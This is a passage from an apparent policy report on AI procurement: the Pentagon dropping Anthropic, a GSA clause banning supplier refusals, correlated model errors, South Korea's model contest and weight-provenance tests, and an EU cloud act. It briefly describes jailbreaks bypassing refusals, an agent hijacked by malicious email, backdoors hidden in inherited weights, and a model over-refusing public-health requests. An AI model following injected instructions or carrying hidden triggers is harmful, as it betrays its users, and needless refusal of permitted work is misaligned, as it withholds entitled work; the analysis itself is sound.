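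Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which builds the military's Maven intelligence system, said the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Neither man is neutral, because Michael helped bring about the exclusion and Palantir depends on the department's contracts. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's restrictions, such as its lack of agents, and did not compare the models themselves.

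Contractors had to respond too. Trade associations told the California court that members had lost contracts and frozen partnerships, and one of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic predicted that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the full measures stood, but the injunction blocked most of them. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome still advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

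The dispute shows that domestic origin does not guarantee supply. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about terms, and the government ended the relationship. No foreign government interfered, and Anthropic did not withdraw its model. Domestic jurisdiction may even have made the dispute more serious, because Hegseth could threaten to force an American company to supply its model, a power he would struggle to use against a French company.

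### How many suppliers are left

Michael told reporters that, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, the department had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". His solution was to buy from several companies, but not many American companies qualify.

At the start of 2026, four US developers had both a model at or near the frontier and federal agreements to supply it. Each had signed an agreement with the Defense Department in mid-2025 worth up to $200 million. GSA had also negotiated introductory offers for civilian agencies through its OneGov programme.

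| Company | Model | GSA's introductory price in 2025 | Announced end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | $1 per agency | August 2026 |
| Google | Gemini | 47 cents per agency | End of 2026 |
| xAI | Grok | 42 cents per agency | March 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude | $1 | GSA suspended access in February 2026 |

Anthropic's exclusion leaves the Defense Department with three suppliers of frontier models. Other American companies, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, also train models, but theirs have generally trailed the best. Counting products can also overstate the number of suppliers. GSA made a deal for Microsoft's Copilot, which has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so an agency that uses both Copilot and ChatGPT may have two contracts but only one underlying supplier. GSA's newest direct OneGov partner, a small Maryland firm called (US)AI, is offering discounts on software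 licences and pilots until September 2028, according to Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*. This deal adds a software vendor, but probably not a frontier model.

A preference for American AI excludes few real substitutes for the most capable models, because the strongest foreign models are Chinese and agencies have other reasons to avoid them. It excludes more substitutes for routine work, where a French or Canadian model might be good enough. If the government fell out with a second American developer, it might regret having no experience with the French or Canadian models.

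The introductory prices could make that problem worse. They are far below the cost of running the service, so they are best understood as a way to win customers. When an offer ends, the agency has to negotiate a new price, switch suppliers or give up the tool. For example, an agency with 10,000 users that went from paying $1 a year to $20 per user per month would pay $2.4 million a year. By then its staff would have built their routines around the product. The Defense Department took about seven months to replace Claude under direct orders, and an agency would have to weigh a similar effort against paying the higher price. With three or four suppliers, it can still bargain, but less effectively if all their offers end within a few months of one another.

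### The ban on refusals

A week after the break with Anthropic, GSA published the March draft of its purchasing clause. Besides the American-only rule, the draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, interpreted this as a response to the dispute, meant to stop suppliers' safety rules from blocking lawful government work.

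The government had a reasonable complaint. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Public health officials have to ask about dangerous diseases, and it is frustrating when a filter designed for the general public gets in the way. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials and courts should decide what the government may do, rather than a company through its terms of service.

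But the term could have removed useful protection. Developers usually train a model to refuse some requests, run filters around it, and set terms of use. Under the draft, suppliers did not have to retrain the model or change its weights, so trained refusals could stay. Suppliers would have had to lift the filters and terms of use wherever they blocked a lawful task. Very few laws require such safeguards, so almost all of them are "discretionary".

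Filters matter because jailbreaks often get past trained refusals. However, a filter cannot distinguish a scientist's request from one sent by a thief with the scientist's password, or by the scientist's AI agent after a malicious email has hijacked it. Only the scientist's request has a lawful government purpose, but the text of all three may be identical. A supplier that wanted to be sure of complying might have switched the filter off for every government account, which would also have helped the thief.

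A use can also be lawful even if the model is bad at it. For example, the law may permit an autonomous weapon that the model controls badly. Anthropic objected to that use partly because of reliability, and requiring a model to answer does not make its answers more reliable.

Unlike the American-only rule, the ban on refusals was open to negotiation in individual orders, so a cautious agency could have kept the filters. The solution Anthropic and the disease agency reached is probably better. They worked with the cloud partners to adjust the model's use to the agency's work and expertise, which takes more effort than a general ban on refusals but leaves the safeguards in place for everyone else.

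It is unclear whether GSA's final clause keeps any duty not to refuse. The clause deals with a model's behaviour mainly through notice of changes, government testing and a right to suspend use. At the Defense Department, Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 still requires "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. If all the remaining suppliers accept it, the military will have several models under the same terms, and no supplier's contract will rule out the uses that Anthropic refused.

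### When different models make the same mistakes

Dependence on a few suppliers creates a risk of shared failure. If thirty agencies use the same model, the same misreading of a tax rule can appear in all of them, and a bad update or an outage affects them all. Buying from a second company protects against the loss of the first, but much less against errors if the two companies' models tend to make the same ones.

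Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests and a task in which models matched CVs to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them in different ways.

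Shared training material is a likely cause, because developers draw on much of the same web text and sometimes on each other's outputs. Some of the agreement may come from faulty tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same error. This could inflate the measured agreement especially among the best models, since they make few real errors.

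Later work found that models also give similar answers to questions with no right or wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. An agency that asked several models for independent ideas might therefore get fewer than it expected.

A small example shows how much correlation matters. Suppose an office runs 10,000 benefit claims through two models and sends a claim to a person only when the models disagree. Each model is wrong on 5 per cent of claims. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong on the same claim is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is

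0.05² + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0215, or 2.15 per cent.

The office misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose that when both models are wrong, their answers match a third of the time if the models are independent and 60 per cent of the time if they are correlated.

| Out of 10,000 claims | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 25 | 215 |
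| Both give the same wrong answer, so nobody checks | About 8 | 129 |

With one model and no checks, the office would miss 500 errors. A second model still helps in the correlated case, but it leaves about fifteen times as many unnoticed errors as the office would expect if it assumed the models' errors were independent.

Adding a foreign supplier would not necessarily fix this. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share errors across companies, and a French developer may well train on the same English web pages. An agency that wants an independent check could give part of the work to people or to rule-based software. A foreign supplier would be more useful in a dispute like Anthropic's, because a model that makes much the same mistakes as Claude can still replace it when the government orders Claude removed.

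## South Korea's national model contest and the problem of a model's origin

South Korea's government is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign AI by paying Korean companies to build their own. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, the government announced a contest called the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. Companies build large base models with state help, and the government eliminates some contestants after each round.

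The contest is a subsidy rather than a purchasing rule, but to run it the Ministry of Science and ICT had to decide what makes a model Korean. Vought's memorandum left the same question open for American AI. The ministry required teams to train their models "from scratch", which proved hard to define and check, and it disqualified one of the country's largest technology companies over this requirement.

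### The rules and the teams

The government planned to spend about 530 billion won, nearly $400 million, on graphics processors (the chips that train models), data and researchers. It wanted a Korean model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the best foreign ones. In the acknowledgements of its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the startup Upstage credits separate state programmes for processors, data and international talent.

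Five teams took part in the first round: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* described an argument over whether a model with Chinese open-source parts could count as "sovereign AI". The argument had started before the first results.

The news site Digital Today reported that the ministry did not count fine-tuning a foreign model as developing a domestic one. That settles the easiest case but leaves open whether a team may copy a published architecture, reuse someone else's training code, add a ready-made component or train on text generated by a foreign model. Nearly every developer does at least one of these.

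### Upstage's code and Naver's encoder

The teams presented their models on 30 December 2025. Two days later Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a 96.8 per cent similarity between the two models in some LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that scale the signals inside each layer.

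Upstage answered on 2 January with a public session in Seoul, where it disclosed the model's training records. Such records are good evidence of a model's origin because they include the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A model with random weights can only guess, so with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens its loss starts near ln(200,000), or about 12. A copy of a trained model would usually start at around 2. A dishonest developer could fake a loss curve, but faking the matching saved versions of the model would be much harder.

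Ko deleted his report. According to Asia Business Daily, he argued instead in a later post that Upstage had used most of GLM-4.5-Air's training code and had not disclosed this from the start. Upstage said, as reported in Digital Today, that it had reused parts of an open-source codebase, under a licence open to anyone, to help other people run Solar Open, and that it had since corrected the attribution. Ko apologised, and the dispute was over within a week. Yoo (2026) wrote in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute had opened a wider debate about whether the state should keep funding homegrown models.

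No one disputed that Naver Cloud's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in its vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model. Naver said that the encoder was a standard component it could replace, and that the language model was its own work. On 15 January the ministry ruled that Naver had failed the "sovereignty" requirement, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). The ministry accepted that developers everywhere use open-source software, but held that a team must at least reset the weights and do the training itself. LG came first. NC AI had the lowest score and was also eliminated, so the round eliminated two teams instead of the planned one, and the ministry announced an extra call for entrants.

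So the contest allowed Upstage to borrow code but did not allow Naver to borrow weights. This distinction makes sense as a safety rule, because borrowed code is easier to inspect than an encoder's weights, which could hide a behaviour such as misreading any image that contains a certain mark. It is more doubtful as industrial policy. The encoder was a small part of the system, and Naver was one of the few Korean companies with years of experience training large models. The ministry could have given Naver until the next round to replace the encoder.

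### The second round

Motif Technologies, another startup, joined through the extra call. On 18 August the ministry kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage and eliminated Motif, although Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, described Motif's results on global benchmarks as strong. 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*, reported that Motif's model had scored 47, the best Korean result, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability.

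The four teams finished close together, as the ministry's figures in 안 (2026), *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*, show.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average of four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Outside experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that the Artificial Analysis tests were worth 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and that Motif got 11.9 of them against an average of 9.48. Ten experts judged the teams' strategy, results and likely contribution, and checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence. The users were 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public. After the first round, the ministry raised the points linked to independence and practical use from 10 to 15. Upstage advanced without leading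 any of the five published categories. The ministry published top scores, averages and the gaps between first and fourth place, but not every team's scores, so outsiders cannot tell where Motif fell behind.

Experts and users may well have noticed faults that didn't show up in the benchmarks. But the state withdrew its support from the team with the best result on the international tests, and the remaining three will get more Nvidia B200 processors. The ministry plans to choose the final two teams at the end of 2026, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *'국가대표 AI' LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 '통과'…모티프 '탈락'* (2026).

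The teams need those processors because their models are growing. 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* that SK Telecom's second-round model has 688 billion weights, up from 519 billion. An American company designs the B200 and a Taiwanese one makes it, so even a model that a Korean team trains from scratch depends on foreign suppliers and American export policy.

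### How similar weights can mislead

Ko's original analysis used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is a poor guide when all the numbers are positive and close to one another, as LayerNorm weights tend to be. Take two short lists:

- (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1)
- (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1)

Their cosine similarity is 4.00 / 4.04, or 0.99, although whether a number in the first list is high or low doesn't predict whether the number in the same place in the second is. The score is high because both lists average 1. Pearson correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's average before comparing the lists. They become (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and their correlation is zero.

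Ko's own company, Sionic AI, repeated the analysis in this way in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and withdrew its conclusion. The company also added two models for comparison: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which nobody suspected of being related to Solar or GLM, and INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
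| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Solar Open had a higher cosine similarity to Microsoft's model than to the one Ko had accused Upstage of copying. The near-zero correlation removes his evidence but does not prove that Upstage trained from scratch. LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 per cent of the model, and someone who copied the rest could have reset them. Sionic AI accepts that these weights alone cannot show whether Upstage copied the model.

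A better test is to compare where models store what they have learned. Every language model keeps a row of numbers for each token. Two separately trained models may both learn that "cat" and "dog" are similar, but they will store this in different columns, because the random starting weights influence which column stores what. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's arrangement of columns. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) look for the reordering of columns that best aligns two models, then calculate the probability of getting such a good match by chance. That probability is about 1 in 10^6918 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and the larger Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta cut down to make it. They found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, although the two share much of their architecture.

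The method classified every pair correctly on a standard benchmark. It also identified SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage released in 2023, as a stack of the first 24 and last 24 layers of Mistral 7B, a French model. Upstage had disclosed this when it released the model. Under the contest's rules, SOLAR-10.7B would not have counted as Korean.

Hiding a copy from such tests is difficult but probably possible. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to two models' token tables, the noise ruined the models before it hid their ancestry. When they erased a small model's token table and retrained the model with a new vocabulary, the test found nothing after 1.6 billion tokens of training but a clear match after 3.3 billion. *Independence tests for language models* describes another weight-based test that still detected related models after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. Both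 papers cover only particular ways of hiding a copy, and a determined developer might find an untested one that works.

An honest developer could also be falsely accused. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they began from the same random numbers, even if neither developer ever saw the other's trained weights. Two developers could start from the same numbers if they used the same software with the same settings.

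### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Questions about a model's origin are much harder to settle when the developer does not open its records, as a dispute over a Chinese model shows. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, although Huawei presented it as its own. The suspected method was upcycling, in which a developer builds a larger model out of copies of a smaller one's layers and trains it further.

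The group's paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, uses a very simple measurement. Each layer of a language model has four matrices for attention, the mechanism that lets the model relate words to one another. For each type of matrix, the method takes these steps:

1. Calculate the standard deviation (the spread) of the weights in every layer, which gives one number per layer.
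2. Rescale the resulting curve to a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves.

The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.97, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pairs with a known relationship, such as a Qwen model and the version Alibaba upcycled from it, also had very similar curves.

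Huawei's laboratory replied that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Critics had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in the code Huawei released (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei said it had followed the relevant standards in using other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The notice is evidence that Huawei borrowed code, but borrowing code would not by itself break a rule like South Korea's. A person claiming to be a former Huawei employee accused the company more directly of reusing elements of Qwen (ETO, *China's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

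The weight evidence is suggestive, and much better than Ko's, because the group compared its score with those of other pairs. The method later reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used. But each correlation depends on only 48 numbers per model, one for each layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the numbers provide less evidence than 48 independent ones would. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the score does not clearly separate related models from unrelated ones. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models "of unclear origin", which seems fair.

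Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recall in *modelDNA* that the online repository for the anonymous group's analysis went offline and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. They built a free tool for such checks, designed on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed copy. It reports a match only at a probability of 90 per cent or more, and labels anything between 50 and 90 per cent inconclusive. On 15 models with documented parents, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and made no false matches.

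If Washington issued an exclusion order against Alibaba alone, covering its models and everything built from them, someone would have to decide whether the order included Huawei's Pangu. A rule based on country would not require that decision, since both companies are Chinese.

### Comparing answers

All these methods need the weights. A buyer of a hosted model has only its answers, and must judge ancestry from those.

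Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a fine-tuned model usually goes on answering much as its parent does. They send the same random unfinished sentences to the tested model, *g*, and its suspected parent, *f*, and record the next token each one produces. They avoid sentences like "To be or not to", which almost any model would finish in the same way. With *T* prompts, the rate of agreement is

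μ = (1/T) × Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)],

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two models give the same token for prompt xⱼ and 0 if they do not.

The rate means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree quite often. In one of the researchers' collections, pairs of separate pre-trained models agreed on 33 per cent of prompts on average, and the most similar pair agreed on 64 per cent. The researchers therefore measure how often the tested model agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. The suspected parent must agree with the tested model more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain.

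Suppose that a ministry sends 1,000 prompts to a model that a company offers as its own. The model agrees with a Chinese base model on 500 of them, and with the closest control on 400. The standard test for a difference between two rates divides the gap by its expected random variation, using the average of the two rates, 0.45:

z = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) ≈ 4.5.

If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. The ministry would repeat the calculation for the other controls, with stricter thresholds to account for the number of comparisons. If every gap met its threshold, the ministry would have good statistical evidence that the model resembled the Chinese one unusually closely.

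With 420 matches instead of 500, z would be only 0.9, and the ministry could not conclude anything. If it sent 10,000 prompts and the rates of agreement stayed the same, z would rise to 2.9 and the model would fail. But a gap of two percentage points might come from similar training text rather than copied weights, and extra prompts make the test more sensitive to both.

The published results show this trade-off. Precision is the share of the test's positive findings that are correct, and recall is the share of true parent-child pairs that the test finds. Collection A has models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and collection B has smaller and more varied ones.

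| Prompts | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Nikolić and colleagues report that the test had a precision of 90 to 95 per cent and a recall of 80 to 90 per cent with 3,000 prompts. When it identified a model as derived, it was wrong at least one time in twenty, and it missed one or two derived models in ten.

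A government should expect more false accusations than these figures suggest. Every model tested in collection A was a fine-tune of something, so a mistake there meant naming the wrong parent, never accusing an innocent developer. Most companies that claim to have trained their own model are presumably telling the truth. Suppose a test catches 85 per cent of copies and wrongly flags 3 per cent of original models. If 10 of 200 suppliers are lying, the test will flag 8 or 9 of them and about 6 honest suppliers, so about two in five accusations would be false.

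Precision was nearly 100 per cent when the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as Ko did. But they picked the false suspects at random, so few were hard to rule out.

The test's precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four, chosen at random, it fell to 55 per cent in collection A and below 10 per cent in B. Unrelated models are also hard to identify. The researchers' list of similar pre-trained models includes Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B and Sailor-0.5B, which agreed 61 per cent of the time, but Sailor's developers in Singapore had made it by training Qwen1.5 further. Using such a descendant as a control raises the level of agreement needed to identify a copy, so the test can miss a real copy of Qwen.

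Nikolić and colleagues did not test models with more than 4 billion weights or developers who were trying to evade detection. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more cautious answer, a short list that should include all of a model's true ancestors at a chosen level of confidence. A buyer could reasonably use such a list to ask a supplier for its training records, but would have little reason to cancel the contract because of it.

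### American products with Chinese base models

South Korea's ministry dealt with companies that wanted to prove their models were Korean. Some companies in the United States have built models on Chinese weights because those were the best available, and have not always told their customers.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, released a model called Composer 2. A user soon found the name of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the software's network traffic. Cursor acknowledged that it had started from Kimi, and one of its founders said it was a mistake not to have mentioned this. Moonshot said the use was authorised. Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the finished model had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

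Prime Intellect, also in San Francisco, was more open about the origin of INTELLECT-3, the model in Sionic's comparison, and named GLM-4.5-Air as its base from the start. Further training changed over 90 per cent of the LayerNorm weights in the early layers, but by such small amounts that their correlation with GLM-4.5-Air's still rounded to 1.

Both products come from American companies with American staff and servers, but a comparison of model weights would trace both to China. A federal agency that bought either one could call American engineers when something went wrong. However, the product could contain hidden behaviour from the Chinese base model, and its next version might depend on a Chinese company continuing to publish its weights.

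### The nationality of training data

A model can also influence a foreign one through training data, even if no weights are copied. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors.

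It is uncertain how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

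If the accusation is right, some of these models' ability came from American models, though they are Chinese by every test of weights and ownership. A rule as broad as the DHS phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but written to cover the use of American models, would count them as American. Nobody proposes such a rule, and it would be useless for security. But an American company that trains on a Chinese model's answers can fairly ask why the same logic should make its product Chinese.

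Comparing weights cannot show whether one model was distilled from another, and Bin Adil and Aamir say their tool cannot detect distillation. Comparing the models' answers might reveal a resemblance, but could not show whether it came from copied weights, distillation or similar training data.

The problem also affects the Korean contest. Upstage generated about 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text to train Solar Open because the web has too little good Korean text. Even a model trained from random starting weights may therefore have learned partly from machine-generated text and from sources outside Korea.

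Other kinds of data can also be hard to assign to a country. A web page may have a Korean author, be stored on an Irish server and be collected by an American organisation, and a training set has billions of such pages. Licensed text is simpler because a contract names the owner, so a court would recognise a Korean broadcaster's archive as Korean. A model's answer is harder to assign because it depends on the person who wrote the prompt, the company that trained the model and the people who wrote its training data.

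The country that training text comes from is probably a poor guide to safety, because a saboteur can publish poisoned pages from anywhere. A buyer would learn more by asking how the developer filtered the data and who could alter it. The text's origin matters more for the industrial aim, because a state that pays for good text in its own language, as South Korea does, helps all its developers. Under the older trade rules, the text's origin might not matter, because training would probably count as a substantial transformation of the text.

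### Four possible legal tests

A legislator who wanted a clear rule could choose among several tests for whether a model is domestic. The first is South Korea's, which requires a domestic developer to have trained the model from random starting weights. The second is the share of computing power used domestically. The European Union already uses a similar test for a different purpose. Under European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The third test is the owner's nationality, and the fourth is who can change the model once the buyer is using it.

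The table applies them to five systems, from the point of view of a buyer in the country where each is sold. For computing power, it uses the EU's one-third threshold, which the Commission did not intend as a test of nationality.

| System | Random starting weights | Computing power | Owner | Control over updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver's model with Alibaba's vision encoder | Foreign | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic |
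| Cursor's Composer 2 | Foreign | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic |
| DeepSeek's R1, unchanged, on a US agency's own servers | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign | Domestic |
| New model that a Texas company trains on a Chinese model's answers | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic |
| Model that a Chinese group's subsidiary trains in Ohio and hosts there | Domestic | Domestic | Foreign | Foreign |

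Random starting weights are the easiest thing to verify, at least if the developer keeps good records. Checking for them detects inherited weights no matter how much a company has trained them since, which is what a buyer worried about hidden behaviour wants. But this test doesn't distinguish a borrowed encoder from a borrowed language model, or take into account who owns the Ohio subsidiary. Starting again from random weights also means paying to repeat work that others have already done. South Korea can justify this cost because it wants its companies to learn how to train models, but an agency that needs a program to sort letters gains nothing from it.

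The test of computing power rewards real work, but the EU's threshold is low for deciding a model's origin. If the original took 3 units of computing power, the modifier has to use just over 1, which is a quarter of the new total. A Chinese company could therefore do three quarters of a model's training, and the model could still count as American. Composer 2 would pass easily, because Cursor says its own training used three times as much computing power as the base model's, which is nine times the threshold. The Commission set the threshold to decide who is responsible for a modified model, and a quarter may well be enough for that. But it is a poor measure of how much of the original remains. Companies could also pass by running useless extra training, and often only the developers know how much computing power was used.

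Ownership is easy to look up and useful for deciding whom to sue. A rule based on ownership would admit Composer 2 regardless of its connection to Kimi. It would also make a Korean model foreign on the day an American company bought its developer, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

Judging a model's origin by who controls its updates matches the risks of interference and lost supply most closely. This test would let an agency run DeepSeek's R1 on its own isolated machines, which DHS has forbidden, and would reject a hosted service that a foreign owner could alter. However, it would miss behaviour that was already in the weights when the agency received them.

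A government worried about that last danger needs to know a model's ancestry even if it decides to ignore the model's nationality. It could require suppliers to name every model whose weights they started from, keep the training records and accept liability for a false answer. It could then use ancestry tests for spot checks, and suppliers could use their records to contest a mistaken result. Over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, according to a study that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Their tool can check an open-weight model of 7 billion weights in about two minutes on an ordinary internet connection, so even a small reseller could find out more about a model's ancestry than it usually does.

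## The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Union is considering a rule based on who controls the servers a model runs on, whereas South Korea's ministry looked at who had trained the model. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would require public bodies in all 27 member states to buy cloud services (computing provided over a network) from suppliers with a recognised level of protection from foreign control.

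The Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments vote, must agree on a text before it becomes law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing last updated on 18 November, lists it as legislation in progress. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament wanted the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry compete. In December, *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026) described a Parliament report that pushes back against the Commission's enthusiasm for AI. The Act would apply one year after it enters into force, so it cannot bind any buyer before the end of 2027.

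### Which rules apply to AI models

The main buying rules cover cloud services, including remote access to an AI system hosted by someone else. But a recital, an explanatory paragraph before the binding text, limits this to "the delivery and making available" of the system. The definition of cloud services excludes the AI system itself and the model inside it.

A German ministry could therefore run a DeepSeek model on a German-owned cloud and still meet the strictest level. If it ran the model on its own machines, the levels would not apply, because it would not be buying a cloud service. The US order on DeepSeek bans both arrangements for civilian agencies.

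The levels address risks from the host, such as exposed data, forced changes and loss of service, but not behaviour hidden in a model's weights. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets safety duties for models from any country, but it does not address foreign control.

A few provisions cover AI systems. Buyers of innovative AI systems would have to award points for European value, and the Commission could buy AI systems on behalf of national authorities. The proposal would also offer computing time to advanced AI projects involving at least three member states, which is a subsidy rather than a buying rule.

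### The fear of access and shut-off

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and the provider can challenge it.

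Moving the servers to Frankfurt therefore does not remove the risk. Encryption protects stored files if only the customer has the key, but it helps less with a hosted model, which has to read a prompt to answer it. Special chips can shield the prompt from the operator during processing, though the customer then has to trust the chips.

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. The US government has the legal power to demand such data, but there is no public evidence that it has used that power to obtain French citizens' data from Microsoft.

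The evidence of interruptions is better. President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Both statements can be true, since Khan could have lost his email while the court kept its service. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

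European sanctions can have the same effect. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, a few days after the EU sanctioned Nayara. It restored them after Nayara went to court in Delhi. An Indian official could therefore have the same concern about EU sanctions that the Commission has about US sanctions.

Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* gives the example of a leading American AI model that was abruptly suspended nine days after the Commission published its proposal. The proposed levels would only partly address such a suspension. A European cloud company that resells access to a closed American model loses the model when the developer withdraws it, even if its servers are European, whereas an open-weight model would keep running.

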